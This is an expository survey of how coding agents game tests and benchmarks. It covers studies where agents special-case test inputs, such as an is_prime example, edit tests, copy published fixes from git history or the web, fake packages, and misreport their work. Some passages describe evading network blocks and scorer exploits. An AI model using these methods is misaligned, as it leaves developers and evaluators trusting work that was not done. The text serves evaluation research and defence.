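An experiment can separate inability from fitting the tests on purpose by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by altering tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer, so that a test might require `is_prime(7)` to be false. The "conflicting" version kept the correct test and added a second that required a different answer for the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by ignoring them.

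GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems it passed only 2.9%. Some of these passes came from editing the test files, which was the usual method for the Claude models. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and wrote code that special-cased the test input:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 7:
        return False
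    return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, int(n**0.5) + 1))
```

This function is correct for every number except the one in the altered test. Special-casing can't by itself satisfy two tests that require different answers for the same input, so some agents wrote functions that counted how often they had been called and changed their answer the second time. Others wrote functions that returned an object that compared as equal to whatever the test checked it against.

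These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Their results do rule out the explanation that the agent overlooked a case. When an agent writes `if n == 7` in `is_prime`, its code handles 7 separately and gives the wrong answer for it.

### Passing every test without the requested library

*ImpossibleBench* does not show what agents do when the tests are correct and the task is possible. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written with React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and asked them to rebuild it with Angular, another such toolkit. The result had to be a library that other applications could reuse. The researchers wrote 222 browser tests, and the original table passed all of them. The agents could not read the tests, but in two of the three conditions they could run them and see which failed.

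A browser can't open a library by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. The researchers checked whether it did for four functions: selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. GitHub's Copilot CLI attempted the task three times per condition with each of two models:

| | No tests | Tests, with a warning that they are not the goal | Tests, without the warning |
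|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | 165–189 | 222 in every run | 222 in every run |
| Claude Opus 4.7: runs that bypassed the library | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5: tests passed | 148–173 | 161, 221 and 222 | 221–222 |
| GPT-5.5: runs that bypassed the library | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In seven runs, the agent wrote at least one of the functions directly into the demo, while the library either lacked that function or had its own unused version. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The run that scored 161 never used the tests it had but produced a working library.

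To confirm that the unused versions did nothing, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with empty functions. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change to a library that Claude's demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

The tests also helped a great deal. Agents without them delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours, while agents with them got nearly every behaviour working. But work that the tests didn't measure suffered. Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run without the researchers' tests, and none in the six runs with them.

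The agents in this experiment built demos that really did sort and resize tables, and they didn't memorise answers. But they neglected where the code belonged, which no test checked. In one run, GPT-5.5 stated that its plan was to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". The experiment had only one task and three runs per condition, so it shows that this can happen with capable agents and honest tests, but not how often.

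### Tests that agents write for themselves

A new request often comes without tests, so agents write their own. The same model then decides both what the code should do and how to check it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied this with 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. Six models wrote programs and ran their own checks before submitting them. Of the 926 programs submitted, 249 (27%) were wrong.

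Language models then read the records of those 249 runs and classified the weaknesses in the agents' checks. A run could have several:

| Weakness | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on distorted shapes |
| The checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took properties such as the symmetry of a matrix as proof that the calculation was right |
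| The code and the tests shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the same misreading to calculate the expected answers |
| The agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna introduced a fault in an untested final edit |
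| The test accepted almost any answer | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

The shares are approximate because the three models that classified the runs agreed completely on only 104, and a fourth model decided the rest. Hamdi and colleagues also examined only failed runs. Successful agents may have used equally narrow tests but written better code, so the 73.1% doesn't show that narrow tests caused the failures.

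Another of their results suggests that writing tests is a separate skill from writing code. When models wrote code and tests without running anything, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra was slightly worse at writing programs (82.4%) but much better at writing tests (82.6%).

An agent's own check may not run the project's code. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) searched 2,283 published attempts at repair tasks for scripts in which the agent had built a simplified stand-in for the real software. In all five cases that qualified for closer study, the script passed both with the agent's patch and with the unrepaired code, so the removal check from the previous section would have exposed the mistake. Two of the five agents submitted their patches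 after seeing the script pass. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

A common stand-in is a mock, an object that replaces a real component during a test. A mock database, for instance, returns prepared answers, so the test runs quickly and gives the same result every time. But those answers reflect only what the mock's author believed about the real database. If the shop's agent writes a mock that returns 0 for a missing score, its code can pass even though the real database returns `None`.

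Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2,168 projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those credited to a coding agent added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. They identified mocks by names such as `mock` or `fake` and didn't check whether each was appropriate. Agents may also work on tasks that need more mocks. Adding mocks more often could hide errors, but these figures don't show that it does.

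Gao describes a mock hiding an error in a real Django test. Programs often collect output and send it on in batches, and calling `flush` sends whatever is waiting. Django had a wrapper around the output stream whose `flush` did nothing. In simplified form, the project's test for the fix was:

```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert stream.flush.called
```

Here `stream` is a mock that records whether anything called its `flush`. A small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, added a flush to `write` and left the wrapper's own `flush` unchanged. The test passed because its two writes called the mock's `flush`, but the explicit call to the wrapper's `flush` still did nothing. Gao exposed this fault by clearing the mock's record just before the explicit call. The patch also crashed on output objects that have `write` but no `flush`.

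### Does training on test results encourage this?

AI companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a programming task many times, a program runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the steps in the attempts that pass more likely. A wrong attempt that passes receives the same reward as a correct one. On a task the model can't yet solve, every pass is false, so training can only reinforce whatever produced the false passes. This is the retry problem again, except that training also changes how the model does later work.

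Some direct evidence supports this. According to Zhao and colleagues, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that exploits rose from 0.6% to 13.9% after reinforcement learning. They also cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) in which including 1% cheating examples in an earlier stage of training triggered severe cheating during reinforcement learning. Ahmed and colleagues cite a similar finding by Baker and colleagues (2025), who saw models learn to disable tests instead of improving the code.

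Those experiments concern outright exploits, which were rare in *SpecBench*. Ma and colleagues list it as an open question whether training also makes an agent neglect a library that no test measures. Comparing models doesn't settle the question either. Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, but in *ImpossibleBench* the more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both results could reflect ability alone, because a better programmer combines database features more successfully and also finds more ways around an impossible test.

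### Can an agent fairly take the tests as the request?

In test-driven development, programmers write the tests first and treat them as a precise statement of what the code should do. An agent that receives tests and a vague description could reasonably treat the tests the same way. Tests can also be more up to date than the documentation, in which case the agent should follow the tests.

This defence holds for some of the results. The loosest instruction in Zhong and colleagues' experiment told agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. Under that instruction, GPT-5 and the older model o3 both passed the tests on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, but an agent given two incompatible orders has to break one. In the one-off tasks, an agent might also suspect that the changed answer was the new requirement.

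This explanation fits other results less well. Both models stayed above 85% even without the order to pass all the tests. In the conflicting tasks, two tests required different answers for the same input, so the agents could not infer a coherent requirement from them. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions to stop and report such problems. In *Building to the Test*, the agents left out part of the request even though the task description explicitly asked for reusable parts instead of a single demo, and one version of the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

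Even when tests are the only specification, they are examples of a general rule. Someone who asks for a C compiler and supplies 46 test programs expects it to compile other programs too. The lookup table passes the tests but doesn't satisfy any sensible reading of the request. The Django patch that showed a placeholder for unconvertible values is easier to excuse, because neither the bug report nor the visible test mentioned such values.

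### Which remedies help

Clearer instructions are the cheapest remedy, and their effect varies greatly. The table shows the share of conflicting tasks that agents passed in *ImpossibleBench*, where lower is better:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
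| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop let the agent submit a phrase instead of another attempt. Without this option, the harness prompted the agent for a new attempt after each failure, so part of the original cheating rate may come from giving agents no acceptable way to finish. The option was much less effective at reducing cheating with Claude Opus 4.1.

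Asking the agent to review its own work for signs of gaming has produced mixed results. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiment, a review after every improvement reduced the share of kernels that were faster only in isolation from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, the same kind of review raised the corresponding share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from fitting its code to them. In *ImpossibleBench*, this reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. In *Building to the Test*, agents without tests likewise missed many behaviours. Hiding only a test's text is not enough if the agent still learns whether its patch passed. When Ahmed and colleagues gave Claude only the pass or fail result of a generated test, 13 of the 18 patches that eventually passed were still wrong.

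A compromise is to let the agent use some tests and keep others for a final check. Suppose each set wrongly accepts 5% of bad patches, and the two sets' mistakes are unrelated. An agent that makes ten bad attempts then has a 40% chance of getting one past the visible tests, but only a 2% chance of getting one past both sets. The benefit shrinks if both sets miss the same bugs, or if the developer sends every rejected patch back for another try. *SpecBench* suggests holding out tests that combine features the visible tests check separately. Showing the agent such tests instead reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points for the SQL database but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler.

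Another agent can write those extra tests. Hamdi and colleagues paired a coder with a tester that worked from the task description and never saw the coder's source code or conversation. The tester kept its tests from one version to the next, told the coder what was wrong, and decided when to submit. In one run, the coder's first program matched a known solution almost exactly, but the tester found that it failed with other shapes and loads. After two corrections, the program passed all 27 of the tester's checks and the researchers' own.

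When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, 6 of 85 submissions were wrong, compared with 10 when they swapped roles. Working alone and without running any code, Astra got 15 of 85 wrong and Fable got 11. The pairs could also run and revise their programs, but the researchers did not test either model alone with those tools, so the improvement could come from the independent tests, from running the code, or from the extra computation.

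## How can an agent get a passing score without solving the task?

An agent can copy a published fix, change the tests, or exploit a fault in the scorer, the program that grades its work. Copying is the best measured of these. In one study, Claude Opus 4.8 copied the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Unlike the special-casing described in the previous section, copying usually produces correct code. The score is still misleading because it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

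### Where an agent finds the fix

Every bug in a benchmark such as SWE-bench already has a published fix. An agent with internet access may find it on the project's GitHub page or in a later release of the software. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes finding the fix during a run from training-data contamination, where the model has already memorised the fix.

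The fix may also be on the agent's own machine. Git, which most projects use to store their history, keeps later versions when someone resets a copy of the project to an earlier one. *AuraForge* (2026) describes how benchmark builders install a project in its fixed state, so that its dependencies work, and then roll back only the source files. Any other copy of the code on the machine still contains the fix. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model copied the code it was supposed to write from a leftover build folder.

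*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of copying in a trajectory, such as searching for the issue's exact title, downloading the pull request's diff, or looking through the project's history for later changes. *AuraForge* counts a run as retrieval if the agent views the reference implementation or anything directly derived from it. Listing the titles of past changes doesn't count, because titles alone reveal no code.

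### Two ways to measure copying

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports a study by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. An auditing agent read the task and trajectory for 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting (Max), on SWE-bench Pro. It was not shown which runs had passed. Opus had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web in 57% of the runs, and had taken the fix from the project's history in 9%. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

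Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the project's history removed and internet access limited to sites that distribute software packages:

| Model | Standard harness | Restricted harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The 63% measures how often a successful agent had copied the fix, while the 14.1-point drop measures how much its score depended on copying. These differ because an agent can copy a fix that it could have written itself. If Opus had been unable to solve any of the tasks where it copied, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, which suggests that Opus could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. This estimate assumes that the restrictions didn't affect the other tasks. Some of those solutions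 may also have come from the model's memory.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repairs the same benchmark, also reports that an unnamed model copied the reference patch from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them (68%).

A model that often copies fixes can still lose few points in the restricted harness if it could have solved those tasks anyway. This may be true of Claude Opus 4.6, which lost less than one point. Jain concludes that copying is far more common in newer models, partly because of that small drop. But *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (ProPakistani, 2026) reports that the company Datacurve found Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had read the fix from the project's history in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed.

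Jain notes that attempts at copying also became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

### Closing one route after another

Poolside, another company that trains coding models, noticed the problem when the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The new score would have put the model at the top of the public ranking, ahead of much larger models, but its results on other benchmarks had not improved similarly. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes what happened next.

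The model had been finding the fixes in the project's history, so Poolside removed the later versions. Agents then tried to download the projects from GitHub. GitHub was hard to block entirely, because the benchmark needed it to install software and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' source code there. Where Poolside did block it, agents searched web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries, though not all of these searches succeeded.

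*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of training tasks whose history the researchers had already cleaned. In 24 of 66 sessions, the agent still downloaded the project or the diff of the fix from GitHub.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what agents do when there is no existing fix to find. Nine models made three attempts at each of 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. The models could read files but not change them, had no network access, and were given project histories that contained no later versions. Nearly every model still looked for the existing fix at least once. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the repository. It searched the history, tried the network, and then searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the source code. When it found nothing, it went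 back to planning its own fix.

Attempts tended to be more common on the harder tasks, although Gui measured difficulty only indirectly, by how much a task's results varied between runs. Gui's figures probably also include some honest work. The most serious category covers any look at system folders and installed packages, and Gui accepts that looking there was reasonable in a task about a broken build.

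That task produced the only flagged behaviour from Claude Opus 4.8, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's results for the same model contradict this. Opus 4.8 may behave differently when it can only read and plan, or Cursor's prompts may have encouraged it to search. Dan and colleagues found that the newer Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs with the network open. The tendency to copy seems to depend heavily on the set-up as well as the model.

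Gui believes models learn this behaviour in training environments that leak the answer. The study didn't test this, but Poolside's experience fits it, since the jump there happened during reinforcement learning.

### Changing the tests or the scorer

An agent can also get a passing score by deleting a failing test, marking it to be skipped or changing the answer it expects. This is easy to spot, because the edit to the test file appears in both the trajectory and the diff. Editing a test isn't always wrong, since a request that changes what a program does often requires new expected answers. A benchmark can restore its own test files before grading, but ordinary CI doesn't, so a reviewer has to read the test changes.

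Faults in the scorer are harder to see, because the agent may leave the tests and the project's code alone. A scorer usually reads the output of a test program or a file of results. If the agent can replace that program or write to that file, it can produce a pass whatever the code does. The trajectory then shows the agent writing to something it had no reason to touch for the task, such as an installed tool or a results file. With some weak scorers, an agent can pass without tampering. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent that did nothing could pass tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

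*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such faults are using BenchJack, a tool that searches a benchmark for them and writes a program to exploit them. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 faults. On nine of the ten, BenchJack's programs got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code were enough to turn every test result into a pass.

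BenchJack was meant to break the benchmarks, so these results don't show how often agents do this when asked to fix a bug. But Dan and colleagues found some cases in ordinary runs. When agents couldn't download a software package they needed, they sometimes made a fake version of it outside their patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also did it. The agents may have first made the fakes just to get the code to run, but every one of these patches passed in the agent's workspace and failed on a clean copy of the project.

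Agents sometimes go much further to learn about a scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

### How the counting rule can decide the result

Once an evaluator has found runs with cheating, it has to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 40% if it excludes them, and 70% if it counts them as successes.

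METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

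| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR had earlier estimated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the counting rule also affects which of the two models appears stronger.

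Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, as Opus apparently could on many of the tasks where it copied. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

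Access to reference solutions can also distort comparisons between harnesses. *Ouroboros* (2026) compared two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, and agents in both had accessed reference solutions. Removing every task where this had happened in either harness reversed the conclusion drawn from the difference in scores.

### Is it cheating to look up a fix?

A developer who runs into a bug in a public project will often search for an existing fix first. If the maintainers have already fixed the bug, applying their patch is quicker and probably safer than writing a new one. Someone paying for a coding agent might well be annoyed if it spent an hour working out a fix it could have found in a minute. Jain accepts that for some evaluations, access to the web and the project's history is a legitimate part of the task.

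The line between research and copying isn't always clear. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to work out how a program had simulated light to produce a picture. Adams and colleagues saw it find a well-known program of the same kind on its author's website and use it for inspiration. They decline to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. Gui likewise treats some behaviour, such as browsing the full history with a routine command, as honest even when it reveals the answer.

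However, the benchmark's task is meant to represent a new bug, one with no published fix. When a customer of the online shop reports that the rating page crashes, the agent has to find the cause itself. A score that depends on finding published fixes will overstate how well the agent does that. If the instructions forbid looking up the answer, the agent also has no excuse for doing so.

Whether the agent cheated depends on what it was told, but a copied fix makes the score a worse guide to its ability on new bugs even if nobody prohibited copying. Gui counts a fix that the model remembers from training as honest, since the knowledge was in the model from the start, but it is no better than a copied fix as evidence that the model can fix a bug it has never seen.

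The habit of searching can also do harm outside a benchmark. The searches in the experiment reached only an empty test machine, but Gui points out that on a developer's computer they would reach the user's home folder, other projects and passwords.

### Which remedies help

Isolating the grader protects the tests and the scorer. Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there, so nothing else the agent did to its workspace can affect the result. This caught the fake packages described above. It wouldn't catch a fake in the patch itself, so they check patches for fakes separately.

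Isolation is hard to add to a benchmark after it is built. When a coding agent repaired the ten benchmarks in the Berkeley study, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack then found new ones, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to designs that let the agent interfere with the environment that grades it. On four benchmarks with a better design, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit from nearly 100% to below 10%.

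A well-protected grader can still run weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the version Dan and colleagues had repaired, and found wrong patches that pass the tests on 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Isolating the grader does not stop an agent from copying an existing fix, because the copied fix also passes on a clean machine. To prevent copying, the evaluator has to remove the repository's later history and restrict network access. Cursor's harness still allowed access to package registries, which were among the places Poolside's agents had searched for solutions. Dan and colleagues blocked all network access except the connection to the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a package request as traffic to the model, and the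 system blocked it.

Restrictions on network access work only if they are enforced. *ScienceIDE* (2026) had declared that its agents had no network access, but 19 of its set-up scripts had switched it back on. It later found 21 runs in which an agent had downloaded the original code, 13 of which had counted as solved. Even a complete block has drawbacks, since some tasks need the internet, and an agent that can't search is not working as it would for a real user. A block also can't remove what a model remembers.

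Reading an agent's trajectories can reveal both copying and tampering without restricting its normal tools. It can also show whether an attempt failed or affected the result. In *UserSWE* (2026), an auditing agent uses a 13-item list to flag suspicious behaviour, but a score counts as untrustworthy only if the behaviour changed the final verdict. Updating the list takes about one person-day per batch of runs.

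However, an audit finds only the kinds of cheating that the auditor recognises. Adams and colleagues say that their automated judges work well, but only on known forms of cheating, so people and other agents must also keep reading samples to find new ones. Wang, Li and colleagues cite several studies in which automated detectors were unreliable. A model that reproduces a fix from memory may leave no sign of it in the trajectory.

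Poolside also instructed its agents not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the project's history. In early tests, this reduced but did not eliminate copying in a model that was especially prone to it. The instruction makes it fairer to count a copied fix as a failure, because the agent has been told the rules.

Jain prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench, because an agent can use the internet normally without finding the answer there. But outsiders can't check the tasks or tests in a private benchmark, and repeated audits of public benchmarks have shown that both are often faulty.

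## Does the agent's own report say what it did?

An agent's report often matches what it did only in part. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the agents' records. In 37% of the reports, the records contradicted or failed to support at least one claim. Reports also leave out most of what an agent did. This is usually unavoidable, but some omissions hide a risk the reader needed to know about.

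### Who relies on the report

Many developers no longer watch an agent work. They hand over a task and later use the agent's report to decide what to inspect and whether to accept the change. If the work continues in a new session, the next agent starts with an empty context and may have only what the previous one wrote down. Automated reviewers may also read the agent's description of the change, which can influence their reviews, as the next section explains.

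An error in an agent's report can persist after the session ends. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported that there were now 14. The wrong total also went into a project file. After the user questioned the total, the agent had to correct the file through a pull request.

### False, unsupported and omitted

Suppose the shop's agent has fixed the rating function and writes its final message. The message can mislead in several ways:

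| Fault | The report | The record | How a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "All five tests pass." | One test failed in the last run | Compare the claim with the output |
| Unsupported statement | "All five tests pass." | The agent never ran the tests | Look for a test run, then run the tests |
| Omission | "The new test passes." | The new test passed, but an older one failed | Ask about the other tests |

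An unsupported statement in an agent's report may turn out to be true. A report may also leave out something serious even if every sentence in it is true. Omissions are the hardest problem to detect because nothing in the report prompts the reader to look for them.

None of these faults shows that the agent meant to deceive. An agent can write a false sentence because it misread some output, or because messages of this kind usually end by reporting success. The trajectory records the agent's actions but doesn't show why the model wrote a particular sentence.

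### Claims that users challenged

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them. That share grew over time, even though objections overall became less common.

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these misreporting episodes. They kept cases where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, which gave them 395 claims. An admission isn't proof, since a model may simply agree with an annoyed user, so the researchers also compared each claim with the agent's earlier actions and their results. The records settled 339 claims and left 56 unresolved. Some of the 339 belong to more than one category:

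| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request hadn't changed |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line showing only that the check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording, though none of its tests had isolated that component |
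| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

Most of these claims were based on some real work. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes correctly, and the merged code passed 225 tests. A reader could have confirmed the test results and still wrongly concluded that the work was finished.

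The percentages describe only problems that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users readily notice a feature that still doesn't work, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all misreporting. The 37% figure doesn't have this limitation, because it comes from a separate random sample of sessions. Of the 162 affected reports in that sample, 100 contained more than one false or unsupported claim. Some of these claims were minor, such as an agent saying a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button. The sessions come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and company projects may differ.

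An agent's report may be more reliable when it admits a problem than when it claims success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the builder's records. All nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the records. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to check claims of success first.

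### Can a program find the bad claims?

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report and compare each one with the records. Its instructions include checks based on the four categories. The researchers compared it with the same model when it had the same records but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

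| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad claims it flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of its flags that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector still missed about one bad claim in eight. It also raised some false alarms because it required too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that installing packages had created a file. The file had not existed before, and the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

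The researchers tested FaithDetector against their own labels, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. FaithDetector also checks only claims that appear in the report, so it can't find what the report leaves out.

### How much a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured omissions in the same collection of 5,851 sessions that Yang and colleagues used. They matched the claims in each final report to the agent's tool calls. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

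They also gave a language model the agent's report alone and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading a file or running a command. The model's lists scored an average of 0.20 against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match.

Both figures sound worse than they are. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. Four claims can therefore cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. "I updated all twelve tests" would count as a reference to one edit. The other score has a similar ceiling. If the model correctly inferred one action from each of four claims, it would score

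```
2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13
```

and the median score was 0.14. These results mostly show that reports are short. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, and few developers would want to read it.

Reports were also about equally incomplete whether or not the work turned out well. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

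The more telling examples are claims with no matching action. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files, and another reported a push when its log contained no push command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common such claims are, because the model they used to judge the claims was too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims, it marked 66 as supported, while a person reading the same logs marked 36.

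Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from that plan. For example, an agent that planned to edit, test and push but skipped the tests might still report all three steps. But the comparison reduces plans, logs and reports to sequences of six broad action types, so it doesn't show that agents commonly report steps they skipped.

### Which omissions mislead

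Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested whether reports convey particular facts, which is a better guide to their usefulness than the number of actions they mention. Agents worked on 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in four stages: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model wrote questions about facts in the full record, such as failures, decisions and risks. A reader, also a language model, then answered the questions from different material:

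| What the reader had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A developer could get most of the missing information by asking, but would first have to know what to ask about. On 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the gap between the reports and the full record was still 34.8 points at the end.

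In one task, an agent changed how Django handles login sessions and discovered that its change could cause a server error on sites with certain custom user accounts. If a user changed their password and then visited from another device, Django could return this error instead of logging them out. The agent's reports never said that a password change could trigger the error.

In the other task, an agent working on pytest temporarily removed its fix to see how the tests behaved without it. A shell error stopped the command before any test ran. The agent restored its fix, corrected the command and completed the comparison. Its reports included the final results but not the failed attempt.

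The reader scored zero on both questions when it had only the reports, but only the Django omission was misleading. An omission misleads if the missing fact would change what a reasonable reader does next, or if it makes another statement in the report seem to cover more than it does. A maintainer would want to know about the Django crash before merging, whereas the pytest failure no longer affected anything, so leaving it out was ordinary summarising.

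Xu and colleagues asked two language models, rather than people, which of 200 questions would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 scored questions that both models considered relevant, the reader answered 55.3% correctly from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. So reports leave out relevant facts, although nobody has confirmed how many of those facts would change a person's decision. Some questions are about details that few people need, such as the names of temporary test scripts.

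Lack of space explains only part of the gap. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, the share of that test's questions answered correctly rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Merely mentioning more events didn't help. Two annotators found that the largest share of the missing information was about things the report had mentioned, but in too little detail to answer the question.

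### Errors the agent has not noticed

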